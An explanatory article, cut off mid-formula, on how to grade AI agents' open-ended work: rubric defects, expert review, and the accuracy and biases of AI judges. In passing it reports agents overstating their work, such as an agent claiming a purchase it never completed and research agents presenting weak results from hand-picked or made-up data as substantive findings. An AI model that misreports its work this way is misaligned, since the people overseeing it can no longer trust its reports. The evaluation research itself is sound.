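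Each rubric took several weeks to develop and required help from one of the paper's original authors. Grading a single attempt by hand would have taken an expert tens of hours, so an AI judge applies the rubric instead, for about $66 per submission in 2025.

The best agent in the original experiments, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhDs reached 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. By August 2026, Qwen was reporting 93.0% for Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Claude Fable 5 on a simpler variant that grades only whether the code appears correct, without running it. o1 scored 43.4% on that variant in 2025, so the improvement is still large. But Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.48) between o1's scores on the two versions, so the newer results don't show how often current agents reproduce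 a paper's findings.

### How a rubric becomes narrow

One *PaperBench* criterion requires the agent to have trained a particular model, GPT-2 XL, with the settings given in the paper being replicated. This is fair because the task is replication, but in most open-ended work such a criterion would be a needless constraint. The mistake is easy to make because the natural way to write a rubric is to list what the author of a good solution did.

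Suppose the owner of an online shop asks for a plan to move its order records to a new server without losing any orders. An expert writes a good plan and turns it into a rubric:

- 5 points if the plan closes the shop overnight for the move
- 3 points if it includes a way to return to the old server
- 2 points if it names someone to check the new records

Another planner keeps the shop open, copies the old orders in the background, and records every new order on both servers until the switch. The plan also includes a way back and names a checker. It does everything the owner asked for but scores 5 out of 10 because it does not close the shop. The expert can fix this by replacing the first criterion with its purpose, that no order goes missing during the move, and the plan then scores 10.

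The table adds two bad plans. All four plans include a way back and name a checker.

| Plan | Loses orders? | Score when the criterion names the method | Score when it states the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close overnight, copy, switch | No | 10 | 10 |
| Stay open, record new orders on both servers | No | **5** | 10 |
| Stay open, copy at noon, switch at midnight | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| Copy at noon, close overnight, switch | Yes | **10** | 5 |

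Under the narrow criterion, the good alternative gets the same score as a plan that loses half a day's orders. The last plan gets full marks for closing the shop, even though it loses every order placed between noon and closing time.

The better criterion is harder to apply. Anyone can see whether a plan closes the shop, but a grader needs some technical knowledge to judge whether recording orders on two servers will work. This requirement is a drawback because rubrics save expert time by letting less expert graders apply them. A reasonable compromise is to state the purpose, list the known methods as examples, and tell the grader to accept any other method that achieves the same purpose.

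### Defects in expert-written rubrics

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine rubric defects, including needless constraints, which it calls "rigidity". Some of the others make a criterion hard to apply, such as subjective wording, claims the grader cannot check, and several requirements bundled into one. A rubric can also omit something important, measure the wrong thing, count the same thing twice, reward something easy to fake, or give its criteria the wrong weights.

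Aich and colleagues tried to detect these defects before a rubric is used. They had an AI model damage 60 expert-written rubrics in known ways, producing 720 altered versions. They then calculated 17 measures of quality, including the share of five AI-simulated experts who consider a criterion essential. A simple classifier identified the type of damage from changes in these measures 75.0% of the time. Another AI model that only read the rubrics was right 56.7% of the time, and it recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. The classifier had the advantage of comparing each damaged rubric with its original, and a new rubric has no such original for comparison. The classifier also tended to confuse rigidity with measuring the wrong thing.

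Using the same measures, Aich and colleagues found that in 10 of the 48 original rubrics they could assess for this problem, the criteria that the simulated panel considered less essential tended to carry more points. Under such a rubric, work could fail at what matters most and still score well. Human experts might have ranked the criteria differently from the simulated ones, so the finding is a reason to check the weights but doesn't prove that they are wrong.

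Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, applied an earlier version of this list to the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional. Their main AI judge flagged 65.4% of the criteria as misaligned or rigid, and a majority of five judges flagged 55.9%. These figures do not establish that most of the benchmark is defective, because the five judges agreed only slightly more than chance on which criteria had which defects. The definition also covers narrow requirements that the prompt did not ask for. A physician may have good reason to require a warning that nobody requested, and an AI judge that sees only the text can easily mistake it for a needless constraint.

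Dixit and Hosseini tested the effect of bundling more directly. Many criteria in HealthBench Professional award points for "at least one of the following" or "all of the following". The researchers split each bundle of *N* items worth *P* points into *N* criteria worth *P/N* each, and had the same model regrade the same answers. Splitting an "all of" bundle should raise scores, since answers can now earn partial credit. Splitting an "at least one of" bundle should lower them, since one item no longer earns full credit.

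Both predictions held. Splitting all the bundles lowered the scores of six models by 1.7 to 2.9 points under one grading model and by 0.6 to 2.2 under another, but their ranking stayed the same. On MentalHealthBench, a similar benchmark, most scores rose slightly. More than half of the "at least one of" bundles there are penalties, so splitting them reduces the deduction for each fault.

Dixit and Hosseini recommend that benchmark authors split their bundles, but this can be bad advice for work with several valid solutions. The expert in the shop example might have awarded 5 points for either closing the shop or recording new orders on both servers. After a split, each method would earn 2.5 points, and both good plans would drop to 7.5 out of 10 for omitting a redundant step. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that "at least one of" may be what the author intended, and that clinicians would have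 to decide which scoring is better. Splitting an "all of" bundle is safer, unless the parts are worthless without each other.

### Criteria from one report or from many

Even a rubric without these defects reflects someone's view of what good work contains. In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much that view depends on the choice of reference. They sorted 3,079 Chinese financial research reports into 99 types, such as studies of how oil and gas producers operate, and collected the questions that analysts repeatedly address in each type. One question for oil and gas producers is which strengths set the company apart from its competitors, and whether the advantage can last. The criteria specify what to analyze but not what to conclude.

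A single expert report covered a median of 54% of the questions for its type. A rubric based on one report would therefore leave out nearly half of what other professionals analyze. To see how this affects scores, the researchers had ten AI agents write reports and graded them on every question. They then recalculated the scores using only the questions addressed in the expert report that each task was based on.

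Scores rose by 10.5 points on average, and the ranking of the agents changed. The new ranking's correlation with the full ranking, measured by Kendall's τ, was 0.60, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. For ten agents, that means about nine of the 45 pairs changed places. Having fewer questions explains part of the change, since random selections of the same size gave a τ of 0.81. The selected questions also included more of the common ones, on which agents score higher. Random selections matched for this as well gave an average τ of 0.74, still above 0.60, so the choice of report also appears to matter.

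Combining reports reduces the problem by making the rubric less tied to one author's choices. Three reports covered 79% of the questions on average, and ten covered 96% and produced a ranking close to the full one (τ of 0.95). But if a typical professional report addresses about half of the questions, a perfectly good report would get no credit for the other half, so 100% shouldn't be the standard for an acceptable report. On *FinProBench*'s occupation-wide criteria, real professional documents scored an average of 73.7 out of 100, only a few points above the AI agents.

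### Leaving unlisted ideas unjudged

However many experts contribute, an agent may still think of something that none of them did. *SLR-Eval* (2026) deals with this explicitly. Agents must find flaws in 58 design proposals from large open-source software projects and suggest changes. One proposal, from the Kubernetes project, was a way to start all parts of a computing job together, but it could leave two jobs waiting forever, each holding processors that the other needed. The rubrics contain 1,726 criteria drawn from comments by the projects' own reviewers, with an average of 15 reviewers per discussion.

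*SLR-Eval* gives each of these criteria a value of 1 if the agent's suggestions satisfy it, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 otherwise. It does not judge suggestions that neither match nor contradict any criterion, because counting them as wrong would punish agents for noticing real problems that the reviewers had missed. It then combines the values using a weighted tree like the one in *PaperBench*. If three criteria have weights 2, 1 and 3, and an agent satisfies the first and third but does not address the second, it scores (2 + 0 + 3)/6, or 0.83. Contradicting the second would reduce this to 0.67.

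The penalty for contradicting the reviewers discourages agents from suggesting everything they can think of in the hope of a match. Grok 4.6 at its high setting contradicted the reviewers 2.1 times per task, which lowered its score from 0.304 to 0.223. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 0.447, and 35.6% of the criteria were not satisfied by any agent.

A suggestion left unjudged neither lowers nor raises the agent's score. An agent that found five serious flaws the reviewers had missed would score zero, the same as an agent that found nothing. Useless suggestions don't lower the score either, as long as they contradict no criterion. The score therefore measures how much of the reviewers' collective judgment an agent recovered, which is not quite the same as how good its review was. A human expert working alone would presumably also fall well short of 1.0.

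The penalty can also make a narrow criterion worse. The plan that keeps the shop open would contradict the criterion that requires closing it, so it would lose 5 points rather than gain none, and its total would fall from 5 out of 10 to zero. *SLR-Eval* reduces this risk by using decisions that experienced reviewers had debated and accepted, but a proposal that contradicts an accepted design may still be a sound alternative. To find out how often this happens, the project's maintainers would have to read a sample of the unmatched and contradictory suggestions, which takes expert time that a rubric is meant to save.

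## The case for expert review of the whole piece of work

Clients, editors and senior engineers usually decide whether to accept a piece of work by reading it and judging it as a whole, without filling in a form. Expert review evaluates the work of AI systems in the same way, with a grader who does that job for a living.

An expert reviewer can recognize a good solution without having foreseen it. An engineer who would have closed the online shop overnight can still see that recording new orders on both servers keeps them safe. She might also notice a fault that no rubric listed, such as the plan charging some customers twice. She can decide how serious a fault is after seeing the rest of the work, whereas a rubric fixes its weights beforehand. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written patches that had passed automatic tests,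 and the maintainers would have rejected many of the patches.

### Comparing a model's work with a professional's

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's evaluation of professional work, named after gross domestic product (GDP). It covers 44 occupations that account for a large share of wages and involve mostly computer work, drawn from nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, of which 220 are public, five per occupation.

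Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the professional's own deliverable, such as a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a design file. The public tasks take a professional nearly seven hours on average. To grade a model, another expert in the same occupation receives the request, the files and two or more unlabeled deliverables, then ranks the deliverables and explains the ranking. Each comparison takes over an hour on average.

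This method needs no answer key because the expert only has to say which deliverable is better, and the two can differ completely in structure and approach. The model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the expert prefers its work to the professional's, and published figures often add ties. In the original experiments, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with wins or ties in 47.6% of comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

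A win rate measures how often one side's work is preferred to the other's, not how much of it is good enough to use. Two equally skilled professionals would each beat the other about half the time, even if all their work was excellent. Patwardhan and colleagues took a sample of tasks that GPT-5 had lost and asked other experts how bad the losing work was. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", the latter for things like a wrong diagnosis. In another 23% or so, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's. In the remaining ratings, nearly half, the work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. Counting every loss as a failure would therefore reject a lot of valid work. A win doesn't show that the work is usable either, since the professional's work may have been unusually poor.

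The 23% fits with how often the experts disagreed in general. Two experts judging the same comparison agreed 71% of the time. To see what that implies, suppose that every comparison has one right verdict, that there are no ties, and that each expert independently finds the right verdict with probability *q*. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71

This gives a *q* of about 0.82, and a majority of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time. These assumptions are generous, because people with the same training may share the same prejudices, and some comparisons may have no right verdict. But if the disagreement is mostly random, a few extra readers make the verdict much more reliable.

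Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a model to make the same comparisons, and it agreed with the experts 66% of the time, only five points less than the experts agreed with each other. Under the same assumptions, though, the model would be right about 75% of the time, compared with 82% for an expert. OpenAI made the automated grader available to other researchers but still recommended human experts.

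Even with the labels hidden, the work contained clues about which model had produced it. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The researchers removed model names from the files but kept the style, since changing it would have changed the work being graded. An expert who dislikes AI writing, or favors one company's model, could let that preference affect their grades without realizing it.

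Appearance also affects the verdict in a more legitimate way. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and formatting, and GPT-5 on accuracy. A prompt telling GPT-5 to check its files more carefully, with a heavy emphasis on formatting, raised its win rate by five percentage points. Clients care about readable slides, so better formatting is partly a real improvement in quality. However, a single overall verdict does not show whether the slides or the calculations swayed the expert, and the written explanations can only partly make up for this.

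Expert review takes a lot of time. Patwardhan and colleagues collected three deliverables from each model for each of the 220 public tasks, and three experts graded each deliverable. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour or more per comparison, grading one model takes about a year of full-time expert work.

Expert review is also expensive when people use the model for real work. GPT-5 finished a task about 90 times as fast as a professional, in roughly four and a half minutes instead of 404. But an expert seeing a task for the first time needed 109 minutes to assess the result. GPT-5's win rate in this analysis was 39%, so the researchers assumed that the expert would redo the other 61% of tasks from scratch. The expected time is then

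4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The 90-fold advantage shrinks to about 1.12-fold. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because it counts every loss as unusable. But even if GPT-5 had won every time, review alone would have limited the gain to less than fourfold.

### Asking whether a client would accept the work

A more direct question is whether the client would accept the work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) has people answer this question for 240 freelance projects, including architecture, product design, video and game development. Each project has a brief, input files and a professional's deliverable. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took over 100 hours.

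The graders, a mix of trained workers and subject experts, compare the agent's deliverable with the professional's and give one of three verdicts:

1. A reasonable client would not accept it as the commissioned work.
2. A reasonable client would accept it, and it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work does.
3. It also exceeds the professional's work in overall quality.

Three people grade each deliverable independently, and the majority decides. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that get the second or third verdict. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a deliverable could satisfy the listed items and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design.

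In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Agents have improved a lot since, so the figure is now mainly useful for understanding the grading. Many of the failures were obvious. About 36% of deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

The graders agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% in *GDPval*, but this is weak evidence that they could recognize an acceptable deliverable. Because nearly all the work failed, they could have agreed this often by chance. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of the projects would agree about 95% of the time.

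Agreement was much lower when the graders compared two agents' deliverables. They could prefer either one or call it a tie, and they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. They preferred opposite deliverables in only 5.9% of cases. As agents improve, more of the accept-or-refuse decisions will also be close. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall when that happens, and suggest using more experienced graders and giving them more time.

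More time would also help graders find hidden faults. They spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each accept-or-refuse decision, which is plenty to check an eight-second video but not to find a subtle mistake in an engineering drawing. The researchers did re-examine every deliverable that the graders had marked as a success, but this catches only work that was wrongly accepted, not work that was wrongly rejected.

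False negatives are a particular concern because the graders know which deliverable is the professional's. If the professional designed a minimalist logo, a good ornate one may look like a departure from the brief. Mazeika and colleagues tell graders to judge as a reasonable client would and set aside their own preferences. This should help, although the blinded comparisons in *GDPval* offer better protection.

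Human grading also limits what a benchmark can include. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end software, which graders could not easily assess on the web-based platform, and search-engine optimization, whose results take time to appear. A test suite would be a much better way to grade some of the excluded software than a human reader.

### Marking proofs in ordinary language

Mathematicians have long graded work that can take different routes. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, has six problems worth seven points each. A marking scheme allots points for partial progress, often with separate rules for different approaches. Graders, called coordinators, then discuss each student's work with the student's team leader until they agree on a score.

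In July 2025, coordinators at the International Mathematical Olympiad graded proofs by a Google DeepMind model using the criteria they applied to students. They awarded it 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI had three former medalists independently grade its own model's proofs and finalized each score once all three agreed. Its model also received 35 points.

A score that several mathematicians have agreed on is probably more reliable than one person's first impression. But it does not show how often they disagreed before the discussion, so it cannot be compared directly with the 71% in *GDPval*. Mathematicians still have an advantage over people judging a marketing plan, because someone who thinks a proof is wrong can point to the step that fails, and the others can check it. Disagreements about how many points an incomplete proof deserves are harder to settle this way.

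The marking scheme doesn't have to foresee every valid proof. If a student had proved the lemma about zero coefficients without Rolle's theorem or Descartes' rule, a mathematician could still have given full credit. Unlike Lean, a mathematician can also accept a proof that skips an obvious step. But the step may only look obvious, and a fluent proof can make a gap hard to notice.

Human checking becomes much harder with long research proofs. When Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, a panel of 12 referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all of its computer calculations. Hales and his collaborators later removed the remaining doubt with a computer-checked proof. For such work, a proof checker is a more reliable test of correctness, but mathematicians are still needed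 to judge whether the theorem is interesting and the argument illuminating.

### Research graded by the people who asked the question

Research papers have no marking scheme, and a panel of anonymous experts usually grades them. Developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences for such review, and some have been accepted. But *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* argues that an acceptance is weak evidence. Reviewers are overstretched and often know little about the specific question, and a developer can submit many papers and publicize only the successes.

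The decisions also involve a lot of luck. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected roughly half of the papers accepted in the first. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers and they disagree on a quarter, then the first committee alone accepts an eighth of all papers, which is half of its acceptances.

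The researchers instead ran *shadow evaluations*. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and had the paper's original authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. Because the paper was unpublished, the agent could not look up the findings, and the graders had spent months on the same question. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, additional credits for experiments, and full access to the web.

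They completed all of the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers:

| | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Grader's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

According to the authors' comments, the agents chose data and experiments without a good reason and drew conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. They had reasonable hypotheses, but tested them on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, then presented the weak negative results as substantive findings. A test suite could have confirmed that the experiments ran, but could not have shown whether they were worth doing.

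Bias is an unlikely explanation for the rejections, though it was an obvious risk because the authors knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own way of answering the question. The agents proposed directions that closely mirrored the authors' own, so the authors were not just refusing an unfamiliar approach. The agents also had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same problems and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software reproduced nearly all of the failures.

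A clear rejection can be reliable despite some bias, but a borderline paper would be much harder to judge. The study included only two papers because each review took days of an expert's time and few people are qualified to give one. That is too few to estimate how often current agents would succeed.

### Work that has no automatic score

Evaluators can't assume that an agent's results on automatically graded tasks apply to other work, because the evidence so far suggests that agents are better at some kinds of work than others. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes that when progress is easy to verify, agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they do significantly worse when the work requires strategic judgment. When METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success and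 which information to prioritize.

Agents are weakest on the work that is most expensive to grade. One likely reason is that developers can use automatic checks in reinforcement learning, so models get much more practice on checkable work. A benchmark made only of checkable tasks would then overstate how capable the models are in general, which may be the best reason to pay for expert review.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements that November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers did not consider any of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus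 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true only if work can clear the bar without being useful to METR.

Another task reverses the roles and has models score philosophical arguments. METR (2026) also used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments when it tested Opus 5.5. Scoring tasks are much easier to grade at scale, because people judge each argument only once and evaluators can reuse those judgments for any number of models. Newsroom America reports that the models fell short of human performance. But recognizing a good argument is a different skill from writing one, so a scoring task can't fully replace a test in which people grade the arguments that models write.

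Measuring progress with expert ratings also requires the experts to keep the same standard. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes judging eight entries in an AI safety competition, seven of them in one long evening. A script he used to check his consistency showed that his standard had dropped by three quarters of a level. This is one person's experience, but if a standard can move that far over eight reports, it can also move over a year. Evaluators could test for drift by mixing some of last year's work, unlabeled, into each new batch. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

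Longer tasks make all of this more expensive, especially if the grader needs a professional's work for comparison. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars. Grading the agents' attempts would add to that. An evaluator who cannot afford expert review of every attempt can have experts grade a random sample, then use their verdicts to estimate how often a cheaper grader is wrong.

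## The case for letting AI models judge

When experts have time to read only a sample of the work, an AI model can grade the rest. It can read an essay, a spreadsheet, a proof or the screenshots from an agent's session, so it can grade work that no program can check. It can also apply the same instructions to a million attempts. Evaluators can switch to a better model when one comes out, whereas someone has to rewrite a test suite to improve it.

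AI judges are already close to perfect at some narrow tasks, such as checking short mathematical answers against a reference answer, where text comparison rejects many correct ones. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested a judge built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 800 answers to olympiad problems. The judge accepted 517 of the 525 correct answers and only one of the 275 wrong ones.

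An AI judge can also catch faults that people miss. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, had people label 106 attempts at web tasks, then showed them an AI judge's verdicts and reasons. The people changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the agent had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure, after the judge's reasons revealed something they had overlooked. Some may have deferred to the judge, but a reviewer who has to look through dozens of screenshots will miss things.

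AI judges can also be inexpensive. According to *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), the best cheap open-weight models match human pass-or-fail judgments of proofs as often as leading models do, at 1% to 10% of the cost.

### Ways to set up a judge

The simplest design gives the judge the task, the attempt and a reference solution. For a short answer, the judge only has to decide whether the attempt and the reference mean the same thing. For a proof, the reference shows what a complete argument has to establish, but the attempt may establish it in a different way.

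*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) uses a grading method that allows for different valid solutions. The researchers collect several reference solutions to a problem, discard incomplete ones and sort the rest by approach. The grading system matches each attempt to the approach it follows, and the judge scores it from 0 to 7 with a rubric written for that approach. The judge therefore grades a proof that uses Descartes' rule with the rubric for Descartes proofs, even if the first reference used Rolle's theorem. There is still no rubric for a completely new approach.

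Other judges go through a rubric one criterion at a time. The rubric's wording then matters as much as the choice of model. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats the same model with two different rubrics as two different graders. In its example, a shop accepts returns of electronics for 30 days, but a judge with a vague instruction to reward "helpful, factual, and clear" answers may give a high score to a fluent reply that promises 60 days. Nagl (2026), in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, concludes that a rubric written for the specific task improves AI judges' agreement with human graders more than anything else does.

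In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge sees two pieces of work and picks the better one, so nobody has to define what a score of seven out of ten means. Nagl cites a study of legal answers written at three levels of quality, in which pairwise comparisons ranked the answers more accurately than rubric scores did. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses an AI judge instead of experts to compare two models' deliverables on *GDPval*'s public tasks. The judge isn't shown which model produced which deliverable. The firm turns the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players.

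An agent's work may require a judge that is itself an agent. It can open the finished spreadsheet to look at the formulas, run a submitted program, or search the record of the agent's actions. Rosset and colleagues built a judge for web tasks that works roughly as follows:

1. A model writes criteria from the task alone, before it sees what the agent did. When one step both wrote and applied the criteria, the model tailored them to the agent's behavior.
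2. The system rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and keeps the few most relevant ones.
3. The model extracts evidence from those screenshots and drops criteria that turn out not to apply. If the user wanted non-organic blueberries only when organic ones were unavailable, just one of the two criteria counts.
4. It scores the remaining criteria, trusting the screenshots over the agent's own claims.
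5. It looks for side effects that no criterion foresaw, such as an extra warranty in the shopping cart.
6. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The system reports the score for the agent's conduct separately from the final yes-or-no judgment of whether the task succeeded. An agent that finds the right product but reaches a login page it has no password for can get full marks for conduct, even though the user still doesn't have the product.

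### Judges and scripts compared with experts

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 AI judges against expert labels. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and stated reasoning from 1,302 attempts by four models at tasks from five web benchmarks. Two experts labeled each attempt in a subset, and they agreed 89.3% of the time.

The most precise judge, built on GPT-4o, accepted 83.1% of the successful attempts, but about 30% of the attempts it accepted were failures. The benchmarks' own scripted checks accepted just 55.9% of the successful attempts, though only about 16% of the attempts they accepted were failures. One script required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected the same answer when an agent gave it in a full sentence.

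The effect on scores was large. These are the success rates on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks:

| Agent's model | Experts | AI judge | Scripted checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge often made mistakes because it accepted the agent's own account. For example, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

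In *AgentRewardBench*, AI judges recognized valid work better than rigid scripts did, but that advantage depends on the scripts. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared both methods with human verdicts on 120 desktop tasks. Its scripts matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, while an AI judge matched it on 95. The scripts read the application's internal data, while the judge relied on screenshots, in which two values typed into one spreadsheet cell can look like values in neighboring cells.

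An AI model had also helped to repair those scripts. Both the model and the scripts graded 450 practice attempts, and their verdicts differed on 159. The scripts were at fault in 76 of these cases, and the system fixed 68 of those. On the 120 tasks with human verdicts, the repairs raised the scripts' agreement with those verdicts from 85.2% to 94.1%. Finding bad scripts seems a very good use of an AI judge, since a mistaken verdict only means that somebody has to take a second look.

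Better evidence also helps judges. Rosset and colleagues compared their system with an older judge that looks at all the screenshots at once, using 140 attempts labeled by experts:

| Judge | Failed attempts accepted | Successful attempts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Older design with GPT-4o | 45% | 24% |
| Older design with GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% |
| Rosset and colleagues' design with GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% |

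Upgrading the model made the older judge much stricter but only slightly more accurate overall (70% instead of 67%), while the new design reached 81%. This weakens the argument that judges will improve automatically as models do. It also leaves a judge that rejects nearly a third of successful work. On a second set of attempts, the new design agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, so some of these rejections may be matters of opinion. Rosset and colleagues also reviewed 30 attempts that the *AgentRewardBench* experts had labeled successful and judged eight to be failures under their own guidelines.

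AI judges agree with humans most often when the question is clear and the judge can see the evidence needed to answer it. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge and human annotators reached the same verdict on 97 of 100 attempts at phone tasks. *WindowsWorld* (2026) traces most of its judge's mistakes to windows that covered the relevant part of the screen or disappeared before the screenshot. The judges in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) did well at narrow checks on coding agents, such as which files an agent had read, but struggled to tell whether a long series of actions had followed the instructions. Ye and colleagues found that an AI judge alone missed 44% of the safety violations that their combination of programmed checks and AI judgment detected.

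### Judges of mathematical proofs

A proof is all on the page, so a judge can't be missing evidence such as screenshots. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading over 1,300 university-level proofs by five AI models. They were told to give full credit to a valid proof even if it took a different approach from the reference. Seven AI judges then graded the same proofs.

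The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including about three quarters of the flawed ones. The most reliable judge, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 38.0% of the flawed proofs. Stronger models have since come out, so these rates may not apply to a judge chosen today, but they show how badly a judge can do on work that looks rigorous.

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts', but only because its errors partly canceled. It rejected 12.3% of the valid proofs and accepted 39.6% of the flawed ones:

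0.677 × 0.877 + 0.323 × 0.396 ≈ 0.722

An evaluator who compared only the overall pass rates would have picked the judge that wrongly rejected the most valid proofs.

Averaging can also make a judge look more accurate than its individual verdicts are. Luong and colleagues used a judge with reference solutions and marking guidelines to grade proofs by 14 models. On the harder problems, its average score for each model had a correlation of 0.93 with the experts' averages. In a separate test, models graded individual proofs on a four-grade scale without a reference solution, and the best model matched the experts' grade 54.0% of the time. The first judge had more information, but its results were also averages over 30 problems, and averaging cancels random errors, though not errors that consistently favor one model. A judge can therefore be accurate enough to rank models but too unreliable to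 grade a particular proof.

### Known biases

A judge that compares two pieces of work may favor one because of its position. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges on pairs of answers, and all nine leaned toward the answer labeled A even though the prompt warned against this. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and call it a tie if the verdict changes.

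Length bias is harder to correct for, because a longer answer is sometimes better. Nagl lists a preference for long answers among the known weaknesses of AI judges. Formatting may have a similar effect. In *QEDBENCH*, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max gave slightly higher scores to answers with more mathematical typesetting, while GPT-5.2 Pro did not. Evaluators can test for either bias by padding or reformatting an answer without changing its content and checking whether the score changes.

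Two recent checks found little sign that judges prefer models from their own family, which is a common worry. After adjusting for proof quality, Gonzalez and colleagues put the effect between −0.014 and +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ye and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 play both the user and the judge in simulated conversations. The model also ranked first as an agent, by 2.6 points. Its lead was the same when GPT-5.4 played those roles and grew to 5.3 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Other judges may still have this bias, which is easy to check by swapping the judge.

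For open-ended work, the more serious bias is favoring solutions that resemble the reference. Luong and colleagues found that their proof judge was occasionally too harsh on unconventional but correct solutions. Judges can also penalize proofs for omitting steps that an expert would leave out. In complex analysis, two of the *QEDBENCH* judges scored proofs about 0.15 points lower than the experts, who often accepted standard steps without a derivation. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports that an AI model grading students' proofs also marked down skipped steps, even where the conventions of the course allowed them.

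German law examiners may not mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong just because it differs from theirs. Nagl reviewed the research on AI graders of legal answers and found no tests on such solutions. High agreement with human graders on a typical sample is weak evidence that an AI grader would mark these solutions correctly, because most answers in the sample follow the expected route.

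Without the reference, the judge may have to solve the task itself. Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that judges fail on problems they cannot solve. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge without reference answers that rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A sensible compromise is to keep the reference, tell the judge that it is only one example, and have an expert read some of the rejected work.

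Gupta and Joshi report that text with no real content can also mislead some judges. Evaluators should include such text in their tests before they trust a judge.

### Why nine judges are worth about two

Polling several judges can help correct for one judge's biases, but as with human experts, a majority vote is much more reliable than a single verdict only if the judges' errors are largely independent. Gupta and Joshi report, based on Kohli's experiments, that the votes of nine frontier judges are equivalent to only about two independent votes.

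Kohli asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. There were 1,000 such items, and 100 people had labeled each one. If *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, then

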